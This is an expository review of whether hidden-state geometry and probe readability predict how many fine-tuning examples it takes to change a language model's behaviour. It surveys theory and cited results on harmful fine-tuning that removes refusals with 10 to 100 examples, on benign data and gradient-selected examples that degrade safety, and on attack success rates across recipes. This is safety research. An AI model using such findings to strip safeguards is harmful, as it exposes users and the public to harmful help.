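# Does representation geometry predict how few examples it takes to elicit or remove a behavior in a language model?

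## Concepts inside a model, probes, and fine-tuning on few examples

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task, a tone or a set of rules. The number of examples needed varies enormously from one change to the next. For new tasks, *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), a mathematical study of pretraining, treats "thousands (or even hundreds)" of samples as remarkably few. Removing refusals can take far fewer. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of a commercial chat model's refusals with ten examples of compliance with harmful requests, although developers use thousands or millions of data points to train such refusals in.

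Refusal is not clearly more robust in later models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples degrades refusal in Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on between 5 and 100 harmful examples. With 100 examples, all six models almost stopped refusing, but the number of examples at which refusal began to collapse varied by model.

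Why ten examples in one case and thousands in another? One proposed answer concerns the way a model arranges concepts internally.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). Since the computation for a token uses all the tokens before it, the hidden state at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

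The 4,096 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space, and the more strongly a concept applies to an input, the further the point lies along that concept's direction. Many concepts can apply at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a single input lies well along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", and potentially "Matterhorn". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by writing the hidden state *h* as a sum of concept vectors, *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ.

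Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offered a theory of why networks might come to represent concepts linearly. Using a simplified model of text, they showed that next-token prediction and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent, the standard training method, together favor linear representations. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on the language model Llama 2.

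Finding a direction can be simple. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected hidden states for true and false statements, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with true statements averaging (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the truth direction lies entirely along the first coordinate. Marks and Tegmark then altered the hidden states while the model was running, and got it to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This second step matters because a direction can track a concept without influencing what the model does.

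### Linear probes and linear readability

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen hidden states to predict some property. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the technique on image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many places in a network without changing it.

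The procedure of Poulis and colleagues is typical. They took sentences with known truth values, recorded the hidden state at the final period and subtracted the average hidden state *μ*. Then they fitted a vector *w* so that

p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

came out high for true sentences and low for false ones, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted a separate probe at every layer and scored it on sentences held out from the fitting. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one (AUROC, in the jargon), so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss.

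A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which sentences the researcher holds out. Probes fitted to sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward on other sentences of the same form. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they got nearly every pair backwards. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. The early probes had apparently learned a surface feature that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

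Linear readability is how accurately a linear probe recovers a concept from hidden states on inputs it was not fitted to. Some papers call it linear accessibility. An accuracy figure means little without the layer, the token position and the test inputs. Even with those details, high accuracy can be misleading because a probe may score about as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, so careful studies run controls for this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the hidden states. In one version, the probe is trained on a growing share of the data, and the description length is short if the probe predicts the labels well after training on few examples.

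So geometry is related to the number of examples needed, though only for the probe. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks trained on arrangements of atoms. A probe given 50 labeled examples from one network recovered geometric information better than a probe given 2,000 from another, explaining about 30% of the variance against 26%. The networks stayed fixed, and it is disputed whether fewer examples would also be enough when training changes the model itself.

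### Fine-tuning and safety training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it turns tokens into hidden states and hidden states into text. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target response. Writing *θ* for the original weights, training looks for a change Δ*θ* that makes the loss small:

loss = −Σ log p(responseᵢ | promptᵢ; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

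At each step of the search, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the change in the weights that most quickly lowers the loss on those examples) and moves the weights a little way along it. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. A run usually makes several passes over the data. If ten examples fit in a single batch, five passes make five steps. Many runs also restrict the change in each weight matrix to be low-rank, meaning a few directions can describe it.

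Safety training is fine-tuning done before release to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers typically train the model on example answers written by people, then optimize it toward answers that human raters prefer. Harmful fine-tuning is any later fine-tuning that weakens this tendency to refuse, intentionally or not. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data sometimes has this effect.

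The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, write it as

ASR = (1/*K*) Σ *S*(responseᵢ)

for *K* harmful requests, where *S* is 1 if a judge finds the response unsafe and 0 if not. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice affects the result. Lee and colleagues ran both a check for refusal phrases and a safety classifier over 91,090 responses, and the two disagreed on roughly one in ten. Mostly these were responses that contained no recognizable refusal but that the classifier still rated safe. A model that has stopped refusing is therefore not always one that gives harmful help.

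### What an example count is

The example count of a behavior is the number of fine-tuning examples needed to move that behavior past a stated threshold, under a stated training recipe. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier formal version of this measure. For a given representation, learning algorithm and tolerable loss ε, that version counts the smallest number of examples *n* at which the loss, averaged over many random draws of *n* examples, falls to ε. The learner in that paper is a probe on frozen representations. For fine-tuning, the training recipe replaces the learning algorithm, and a behavioral threshold replaces ε.

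Which of two representations needs fewer examples can depend on the error threshold, as an example from Whitney and colleagues shows. The task is to say whether the sum of certain input bits is odd or even. One representation gives the answer but is wrong a fixed share of the time, while the other gives only the raw bits. With very few examples, the unreliable answer leads to lower error. Once the examples somewhat outnumber the bits, a learner can solve for the rule exactly, and the raw bits lead to lower error from then on.

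The fine-tuning recipe matters just as much. The following invented learning curves show one model's attack success rate under three recipes as the number of fine-tuning examples from one dataset increases.

| Examples | Low learning rate, 3 passes | Low learning rate, 10 passes | High learning rate, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 22% | 52% |
| 25 | 12% | 54% | 71% |
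| 50 | 31% | 78% | 84% |
| 100 | 58% | 88% | 90% |
| 200 | 83% | 91% | 92% |

At a 50% threshold, the behavior takes 100 examples in the first column of results, 25 in the second and 10 in the last. At an 80% threshold, it takes 200, 100 and 50. Two laboratories could therefore report 10 examples and 200 examples for the same model and data, and both would be correct.

Real experiments vary in the same way. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but trained it to be obedient. Its harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. For Llama-2-7b-Chat the figures were 54.2%, 72.1% and 68.2%. At three passes Llama looks by far the more fragile of the two, and at ten passes GPT-3.5 does, so the recipe can reverse a ranking as well as stretch the scale. (OpenAI let customers set only the number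 of passes, so the recipes may have differed in other ways too.)

The number of training steps matters separately from the number of examples, and stopping too early can make a large enough set of examples look too small. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 chat model on a set of 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

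When the fine-tuning data is harmless, training settings can account for most of the loss of safety. Kim and colleagues reduced the attack success rate after training on one such dataset from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings. The random seed also affects the result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated runs changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, which would put the same setup on either side of a threshold of 0.8.

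For these reasons, counts from different studies are not directly comparable. Comparisons within one study, using one recipe and several seeds, are much safer. Some studies instead measure susceptibility, which is how far the attack success rate rises after a fixed amount of harmful fine-tuning. This measure depends just as heavily on the recipe. In the table, it corresponds to reading across a row instead of down a column.

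### What might predict the count

The literature offers three candidate predictors, which authors often run together under words like "geometry" or "shallow".

The geometry of a model's hidden states includes whether a probe can read a concept from them and how many directions the concept occupies. It describes what the model computes from an input, and it can stay much the same while behavior changes completely. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples nearly eliminated refusal in their six models. Probes fitted to the original models still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts after this fine-tuning, with scores between 0.750 and 0.995. Probes on base models with no safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the same distinction, only slightly below the scores for their safety-trained counterparts, so the concept of a harmful request was already readable before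 the models learned to refuse.

The geometry of gradients and weights describes how training changes a model. *AsFT*, a workshop paper on protecting models during fine-tuning, defines a direction as the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and a counterpart without that training. Moving the weights along this direction preserves safety, while moving them at right angles to it quickly degrades safety. The direction lies in a space with one dimension per weight. Sentences have no position in that space, and a probe on hidden states does not measure the direction.

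Depth in the output tokens means how far into an answer safety training has an effect. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models differ from their base versions mainly in the probabilities of the first few tokens. If a refusal depends on its opening words, a small change to those words might remove it, regardless of how the model represents harm.

A measurement counts as a prediction only if it is made before training and the outcome is measured afterward. *RefusalGuard* tracks how the directions behind refusal drift during harmful fine-tuning as safety declines. This is informative about the mechanism, but it could not have served as a warning because the drift is measured during training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the right order in *Skin-Deep*. They computed a score from the hidden states of untouched models, fine-tuned the models on 5 to 200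 harmless examples, and then measured compliance with harmful requests.

Testing a prediction also requires variation across many behaviors or many models. *Skin-Deep* has only seven models in its fine-tuning test. Probe accuracy in its four main models varies only from 0.90 to 0.96, too little to explain large differences in anything else.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes an intervention on a small model that learned tasks about cities on a map. When the experimenters fed the cities' true coordinates into its hidden states, its generalization score after fine-tuning rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates left the score at 0.17, so the geometry caused the improvement in this constructed setting. The score measures how far the training generalized, not how many examples it took.

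There are three main ways to interpret such results. On the geometric view, fine-tuning on a concept that a linear probe can read takes few examples, because it only has to connect an existing direction to the model's output. On the view that safety training is shallow, refusals disappear quickly because that training changed little beyond the first words of an answer, regardless of the geometry of the concepts involved. On the skeptical view of probes, a probe shows what information the hidden states contain, but not which information training will use or how many examples it will take.

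## The view that linearly readable concepts need few examples

The most developed mathematical theory for the geometric view comes from neuroscience, and it describes a learner that leaves the hidden states unchanged. Other theories extend parts of the argument to networks in which training changes all the weights.

### Few-shot error from the shape of two clouds

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, wanted to explain how people and animals recognize a new kind of object after seeing one or a few examples. Their learner takes *m* examples each of concepts *a* and *b*, averages the hidden states in each group to get two prototypes, and assigns a new input to the nearer prototype. This is a linear classifier whose weights point along the difference between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark also used the difference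 between two averages to find their truth direction.

All the possible examples of a concept form a cloud of points in hidden-state space. Treating each cloud as an ellipsoid, Sorscher and colleagues derived the share of test examples of *a* that the learner gets wrong:

errorₐ = *H*(SNRₐ)

SNRₐ = ½ · [ ‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/Rₐ² − 1)/*m* ] / √[ 1/(*m*Dₐ) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/*m* + ‖Δx₀·Uₐ‖² ]

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, and these are its dominant terms. *H*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*, so the error is 50% at a ratio of 0, about 16% at 1 and 2.3% at 2. The other symbols describe the clouds:

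- ‖Δx₀‖² is the signal. It is the squared distance between the centers of the two clouds, divided by Rₐ², the mean squared distance of *a*'s points from their own center.
- R_b²/Rₐ² − 1 compares the sizes of the clouds. A few examples of a widely scattered concept give a poor prototype, far from most points, so test inputs tend to fall nearer to the more compact concept.
- Dₐ is the effective number of dimensions over which the cloud spreads. If Rᵢ² is the variance along axis *i*, then D = (ΣRᵢ²)²/ΣRᵢ⁴. This gives 36 for a cloud spread evenly over 36 axes and about 1 for a cloud stretched along a single axis.
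- ‖Δx₀·Uₐ‖² and ‖Δx₀·U_b‖² are the overlap of signal with noise. They grow with each cloud's spread along the line between the centers.

Error is lower when a concept's examples spread over more dimensions. A prototype built from a few examples misses the true center by some random amount, which causes errors only if a test point deviates in the same direction. In a space of many dimensions, two random deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the miss causes little error.

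The simplest case has clouds of equal size with no spread along the line between the centers. The size term and both overlap terms vanish, which leaves

SNR = ½ ‖Δx₀‖² √(*m*D)

An error of 5% requires a ratio of 1.645. Let D be 36, close to the value of about 35 that Sorscher and colleagues measured in a trained image network. At a squared distance of 0.5, the ratio is 1.5√*m*, so one example of each concept gives an error of 6.7% and two give 1.7%. At a squared distance of 0.1, the ratio is only 0.3√*m*. One example of each concept then leaves an error of 38%, and getting down to 5% takes about 30 of each, or 60 in all. Solving for *m* gives

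*m* = 4 × 1.645² / (D ‖Δx₀‖⁴)

so halving the distance between the centers multiplies the number of examples by 16.

A linear probe fitted to enough data would separate either pair of concepts in this calculation without error, because the clouds in each pair have no spread along the line between their centers. Yet one pair needs 25 times as many examples as the other. The theory therefore doesn't support the general claim that readable concepts need few examples. The number needed depends on how far apart the concepts are relative to their scatter, and pairs with the same final probe accuracy can differ widely in that ratio.

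Spread along the line between the centers raises the error. If 1/36 of each cloud's variance lies along that line, the formula gives about five examples of each concept for a 5% error at a squared distance of 0.5. At a squared distance of 0.1, the error never falls below about 17%, however many examples the learner sees. The prototype rule can cause part of this error because it ignores the shape of the clouds. Sorscher and colleagues point out that prototypes can keep making errors even on linearly separable concepts. A better linear classifier can tilt its boundary to avoid the directions of greatest spread, but it needs data to learn the right tilt. With up to about eight examples per concept, a classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest margin did no better than prototypes.

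The dominant terms also leave out a noise term for the overlap between the two clouds' own directions of spread. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a review of the derivation by a student, Kishida, includes it in the full list of noise terms. If the clouds spread evenly over the same directions, this term equals 1/(*m*D), and the counts in the simple case double, from 30 to 60 for the harder pair. Kishida reports that Sorscher and colleagues found the term to be small for real image representations. It could be larger for a concept like truth, because true and false sentences about the same subjects probably vary in much the same ways.

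### How well the formula predicts

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on an image network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. They used the prototype learner to distinguish between pairs of kinds drawn from 1,000 others that the network had never seen. Accuracy was 98.6% with five images of each kind and 92.0% with one. With random network weights, five images gave only 56%, so the useful geometry came from training.

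The formula closely matched the errors for individual pairs of concepts, including some where the learner recognized one concept much better than the other. With one image of each flower, the learner recognized 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. In the theory, this gap comes from the difference in cloud size. The formula also fitted the errors of prototype learners that used recordings from 168 sites in macaque visual cortex. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* extends the result to human brain scans.

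To make these predictions, Sorscher and colleagues estimated the shape of each cloud from 500 images of the concept, a hundred times as many as the five-shot learner used. Needing that many examples may be acceptable for a language model, since labeled prompts are often easier to collect than good training responses.

The theory has also worked for concepts more abstract than flowers. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, trained four kinds of image network on 35 rules that a row of pictures can follow, such as "all the same shape", and held out five more. The networks then had to judge which of two new rows followed the same held-out rule as a sample row. Geometry predicted the errors well in all four kinds of network. The predictions depended mostly on the distance between centers, while dimension had no consistent relation to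 performance across the different kinds of rule.

In all these experiments, the learner chooses between two labels and the network's weights never change. Sorscher and colleagues explicitly assume that a single downstream neuron learns while the sensory representation stays fixed. Fine-tuning a language model changes the layers that produce the hidden states, so the clouds can move during training, and the model's output is a long response instead of a label. Even if two examples are enough to find a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, that direction does not by itself determine how the model should write the answer.

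### How many features a learner should use

*Optimal Representation Size* models pretraining as finding the directions along which unlabeled data vary most. A learner then keeps the top *k* of these directions and fits a linear regression to *n* labeled examples. When pretraining data are plentiful and labels are scarce, error is lowest when the learner keeps very few directions. This seems at first to contradict the finding that more dimensions help.

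The reason is that each extra feature gives the learner another way to fit noise. For *k* smaller than *n*, noise in the labels contributes to the error in proportion to

(*k*/*n*) / (1 − *k*/*n*)

With 100 examples, this factor is 0.11 for 10 features and 9 for 90 features. Keeping far more than 100 features lowers the factor again, but the examples then cover only a small part of the space, and the learner misses most of the signal.

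Sorscher and colleagues use "dimension" to mean the number of directions over which the examples of one concept scatter, whereas *Optimal Representation Size* uses it to mean the number of features the learner may use. A concept can be easy to learn under both theories if its center stands out along a few dominant directions while its individual examples scatter over many others.

The second theory has some support from language models. The experiments used probes on Pythia models from different stages of pretraining. With 2,000 labeled examples of positive and negative sentiment, probes on models with more pretraining benefited from keeping fewer directions of the hidden states. But with about 100 examples, keeping many directions was best again. The paper's explanation is that sentiment aligns only weakly with the dominant directions. This exception matters here because fine-tuning can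 remove refusals with about 100 examples. A concept that lies along a minor direction may be readable with thousands of labels but still hard to pick out with a hundred.

Here too the model itself stays fixed. The learner solves its regression exactly, where fine-tuning takes many small gradient steps from the pretrained weights.

### Counting the effort of extraction

If two concepts can tie on probe accuracy and differ 25-fold in the examples they need, a measure that includes the effort of learning should predict the count better. Voita and Titov's description length is such a measure. In the version that trains the probe on a growing share of the data, a sender transmits the first block of labels, uncompressed, to a receiver who already has the hidden states. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far,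 and continue. The total number of bits is

*n*₁ log₂ *K* + Σᵢ −log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | hidden states)

where *n*₁ is the size of the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Confident correct predictions cost few bits, and wrong ones cost many.

The following invented figures compare two representations on 1,000 yes-or-no labels.

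| Labels sent | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| First 10, uncompressed | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Next 90, probe trained on 10 | 27 bits | 81 bits |
| Last 900, probe trained on 100 | 90 bits | 450 bits |
| Total | 127 bits | 541 bits |

Suppose that a probe trained on all 1,000 labels is equally accurate on representations A and B. An ordinary probing study would find no difference between them. Their description lengths, however, differ by a factor of four because the concept is easy to learn from A with 10 examples but still hard to learn from B with 100.

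Voita and Titov also used a second version, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as its mistakes. This version measures effort by the probe's complexity instead of the amount of data. The results of the two versions agreed in their experiments, and both were more stable than accuracy when the probe's settings changed.

Description length is an imperfect predictor of example counts because it sums prediction loss over the whole learning curve, so the total depends on the number of labels. In the parity example from Whitney and colleagues, either of the two representations can have the shorter description length, depending on the size of the dataset. Researchers usually compute description length for a probe on frozen hidden states, but they can also compute it for fine-tuning itself, which gives one way to separate abilities that training brings out from abilities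 that it teaches.

### What happens when all the weights change

The usual way to connect a model's initial state to its later training is to assume that the weights will not move far. Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, approximated a network's output as a straight-line function of its weights:

*f*(*x*; *w*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *w*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) · (*w* − *w*₀)

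Here *w*₀ stands for the pretrained weights, and ∇*f* is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the output on input *x*. Under this approximation, the course of training depends on how these changes relate to each other across examples. A table called the neural tangent kernel, written Θ, collects their dot products:

Θᵢⱼ = ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) · ∇*f*(*x*ⱼ)

An entry of the kernel Θ is large and positive if raising the output on one example also raises it on the other. If the labels *y* are +1 or −1, the loss is squared error and the outputs start near zero, then the loss at first falls at a rate proportional to *y*ᵀΘ*y*. This quantity measures how well the kernel aligns with the labels, and it is high when examples with the same label call for similar changes to the weights.

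If Θ for two examples has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.8, *y*ᵀΘ*y* is 3.6 when the labels match and 0.4 when they are opposite. With opposite labels, the loss starts to fall only a ninth as fast, because training on each example mostly cancels the effect of training on the other.

There is a direct link from this to the geometry of hidden states. If the output is a weighted sum of the hidden state *h*, then the gradient for those final weights is *h* itself. Deshpande and colleagues also tried a version of the score that uses hidden states in place of gradients. For *n* examples, half of them with each label, it works out to

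*y*ᵀΘ*y* = ‖Σ *y*ᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² = (*n*²/4) ‖*h̄*₊ − *h̄*₋‖²

where *h̄*₊ and *h̄*₋ are the average hidden states of the two groups. This is the squared distance between the prototypes, the same distance that appears in the numerator of the few-shot formula, except that here nothing divides it by the scatter. The first gradient step on final weights that start at zero also points along *h̄*₊ − *h̄*₋. In this setting, then, training begins by building the prototype classifier.

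Deshpande and colleagues used a normalized version of the hidden-state score to choose which of 30 pretrained image classifiers to fine-tune for a new task, using at most 25 images per class and no training. It ranked the networks by their accuracy after fine-tuning better than the existing methods they compared. The best network was usually among the top few in this ranking.

This uses hidden states to predict accuracy after fine-tuning, not the number of examples needed. The alignment score describes how quickly the loss falls on the training examples, and a model can fit ten examples quickly without behaving differently on other prompts. To estimate generalization, Deshpande and colleagues used a related quantity, *y*ᵀΘ⁻¹*y*/*n*, where lower is better. In the example with two inputs, it is 0.56 for matching labels and 5 for opposite ones. Earlier work had proved that this quantity bounds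 the test error of certain wide, randomly initialized networks with three layers. Deshpande and colleagues warned that the bound may be vacuous for the deeper, pretrained networks they studied, and used the quantity only as a rough score.

This analysis has two further gaps for language models. First, the straight-line approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and a high learning rate can move them further than that. Second, a language model outputs a probability for every possible token at every position in a response, so the kernel has to cover all of those outputs, and a single label per example no longer describes the training target.

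### Overlap with what pretraining learned

Theorists can derive exact results for deep linear networks without assuming that the weights barely move. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but the features in the middle layers still change during training. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) pretrained such a network on one task and transferred it to another. Each task is a direction in the input space, and the angle *θ* between the two directions measures how different the tasks are.

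If training begins from very small weights, pretraining shrinks the network's features to a single one, the direction of the pretraining task. Retraining only the last layer on *n* examples of the new task then gives an expected error of

sin²*θ* + (*σ*² + sin²*θ*)/(*n* − 2)

where *σ*² is the noise in the labels. The first term is a floor that no number of examples can lower, because a frozen feature cannot express the part of the new task at right angles to it. Fine-tuning all the weights removes the floor. Without label noise, and with fewer examples than the number of input dimensions *d*, the error is

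(1 − *n*/*d*)(2 − 2cos *θ*)

With 500 dimensions and no noise, these formulas give the following approximate numbers of examples needed to reduce the error to 0.1, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

| Angle between tasks | Last layer only | All weights | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3 | 0 | 450 |
| 20° | never | 85 | 450 |
| 30° | never | 313 | 450 |
| 60° | never | 450 | 450 |
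| 90° | never | 475 | 450 |

The geometric view does very well at 10 degrees, where three examples achieve what would otherwise take 450. But at 60 degrees, fine-tuning the pretrained network is no better than training from scratch, and at larger angles pretraining hurts because the network first has to move away from its old answer. Once there are more examples than dimensions, pretraining makes no difference to fine-tuning.

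In the fine-tuning formula, the angle determines the starting error, but each new example removes the same fraction of that error, 1/*d*, whatever the angle. Halving the starting error therefore always takes 250 examples. In this model, good pretrained features reduce the number of examples needed by lowering the starting error, without making the remaining examples more effective.

Tahir and colleagues also proved that standard measures of similarity between two datasets need not track how well training transfers. Transfer depends on how much the new task overlaps with the features the network has learned, which is the central claim of the geometric view. They checked part of the theory on small nonlinear networks, where it roughly predicted the amount of data beyond which pretraining stops helping. But that check covered only retraining the last layer, so the fine-tuning results rest on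 linear networks. A language model also retains many features after pretraining, and a single angle does not describe their overlap with a new behavior.

### Features that the output does not yet use

In the fine-tuning half of *Features are fate*, the network already gives the pretraining task's answer when fine-tuning begins. A model that computes a concept without using it in its output is a more important case for bringing out hidden abilities. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) come closer to this case in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained a network, reset its output to zero while keeping its hidden features, and then trained all the weights on a new task.

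They used diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own hidden weight and its own output weight. The product of the two, *β*ᵢ, says how much the network relies on feature *i*. With few examples, many choices of *β* fit the data perfectly, and gradient training settles on the one with the smallest penalty. The form of the penalty depends on the size of the weights before pretraining and on the size of the output weights after the reset. With *b*ᵢ for the value of *β*ᵢ learned in pretraining, the extreme cases are:

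- Σ *β*ᵢ²/|*b*ᵢ|, when the initial weights are very small and nearly all of their size is in the hidden layer. Features that were important in pretraining are cheap to reuse.
- Σ *β*ᵢ², when the initial weights or the reset output weights are very large. Pretraining has no effect on fine-tuning.
- Σ |*β*ᵢ|, when nearly all of the initial size is in the output layer and the reset makes the output weights close to zero. The network prefers solutions with few features, whether or not pretraining used them.

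The penalty Σ *β*ᵢ²/|*b*ᵢ| expresses the geometric view mathematically for a network that changes all its weights. The penalty for relying on a feature with a pretrained strength of 1 is a hundredth of the penalty for relying equally on a feature with a strength of 0.01, so a few examples are enough to select the strong one. But the network learns the pretraining task perfectly in all three cases, and in two of them doing so does not reduce the number of examples that fine-tuning needs.

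Making a hidden feature larger or smaller does not change which concepts a linear probe can separate, as long as the feature does not vanish and the probe has enough data, but it does change how readily gradient training uses the feature. Two models with the same probe accuracy could therefore need different numbers of examples to elicit or remove the same behavior because of choices made before pretraining began.

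Anguita and colleagues also proved that a network cannot have both the strongest preference for reusing pretrained features and the strongest preference for using few features. Settings in between give some of each and work best when the new task needs only a subset of the pretrained features. That may describe many narrow fine-tuning tasks, such as changing how a model responds to one kind of request.

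To test the theory outside linear networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image network on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard dataset and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart, repeating this for 50 random splits. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved generalization, and larger initial weights throughout the network made it worse. Shrinking the final layer after pretraining also helped at intermediate numbers of examples. These results agree with the theory, but they advise caution in applying it to large architectures because it leaves out their depth and nonlinearity. A diagonal network also cannot combine old features into new ones, so it does not explain behaviors that require a language model to do so.

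## The view that safety training is thin, whatever the geometry of concepts

The theories above attribute a low example count to features the model already has. The rival view is that refusals disappear after a few examples because safety training was thin. It may have changed only the opening words of an answer, or there may have been too few safety examples to outweigh the much larger amount of pretraining text.

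### How few examples it takes

The best-known counts come from Qi and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
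| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Ten examples caused nearly all of the rise in GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses, while Llama's rate leveled off only at 50 examples. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful examples. The share of 200 test questions that the models answered harmfully rose from between 0% and 25.5%, depending on the model, to between 98.0% and 99.5%. The test questions covered kinds of harm absent from the training examples. The effect also carried over from English to other languages, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

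Developers had used between 70,000 and 200,000 safety examples for the seven models with known figures. The amount made no visible difference, but this experiment could not have revealed one because every model was close to 100%. Yang and colleagues also tried other numbers of examples on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and 50 already gave 93.0%. Comparing the models at five or ten examples would have been more informative.

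Harmless data weakens refusals too, though usually less. Qi and colleagues trained both their models for one pass on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly, a second instruction dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively.

Safety training is no more robust in more recent models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. They also gave versions of both models extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates, first for training that changes all the weights and then for training with low-rank updates.

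| Model and extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, low-rank | 5,000 examples, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

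Extra safety training helped little. Even with 10,000 safety examples, Qwen ended up slightly worse than the version with none. The method of fine-tuning mattered far more, since 100 examples with low-rank updates did little harm to most versions. Fine-tuning all the weights also lowered Llama's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, so this result is weaker evidence that refusals are especially fragile than the Shadow Alignment result, where general abilities survived.

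Some harmless examples damage safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that degraded safety with harmless examples chosen because their hidden states or gradients resembled those of harmful data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code (emergent misalignment). The gradients of the insecure-code examples aligned with those of the unrelated harmful outputs, and this alignment distinguished the insecure code from closely matched secure code with an AUROC of up to 0.865.

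However, examples do not have to resemble harmful data to weaken safety training. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, the attack success rate on the Llama versions still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites an attack that removes refusals with just one unlabeled prompt.

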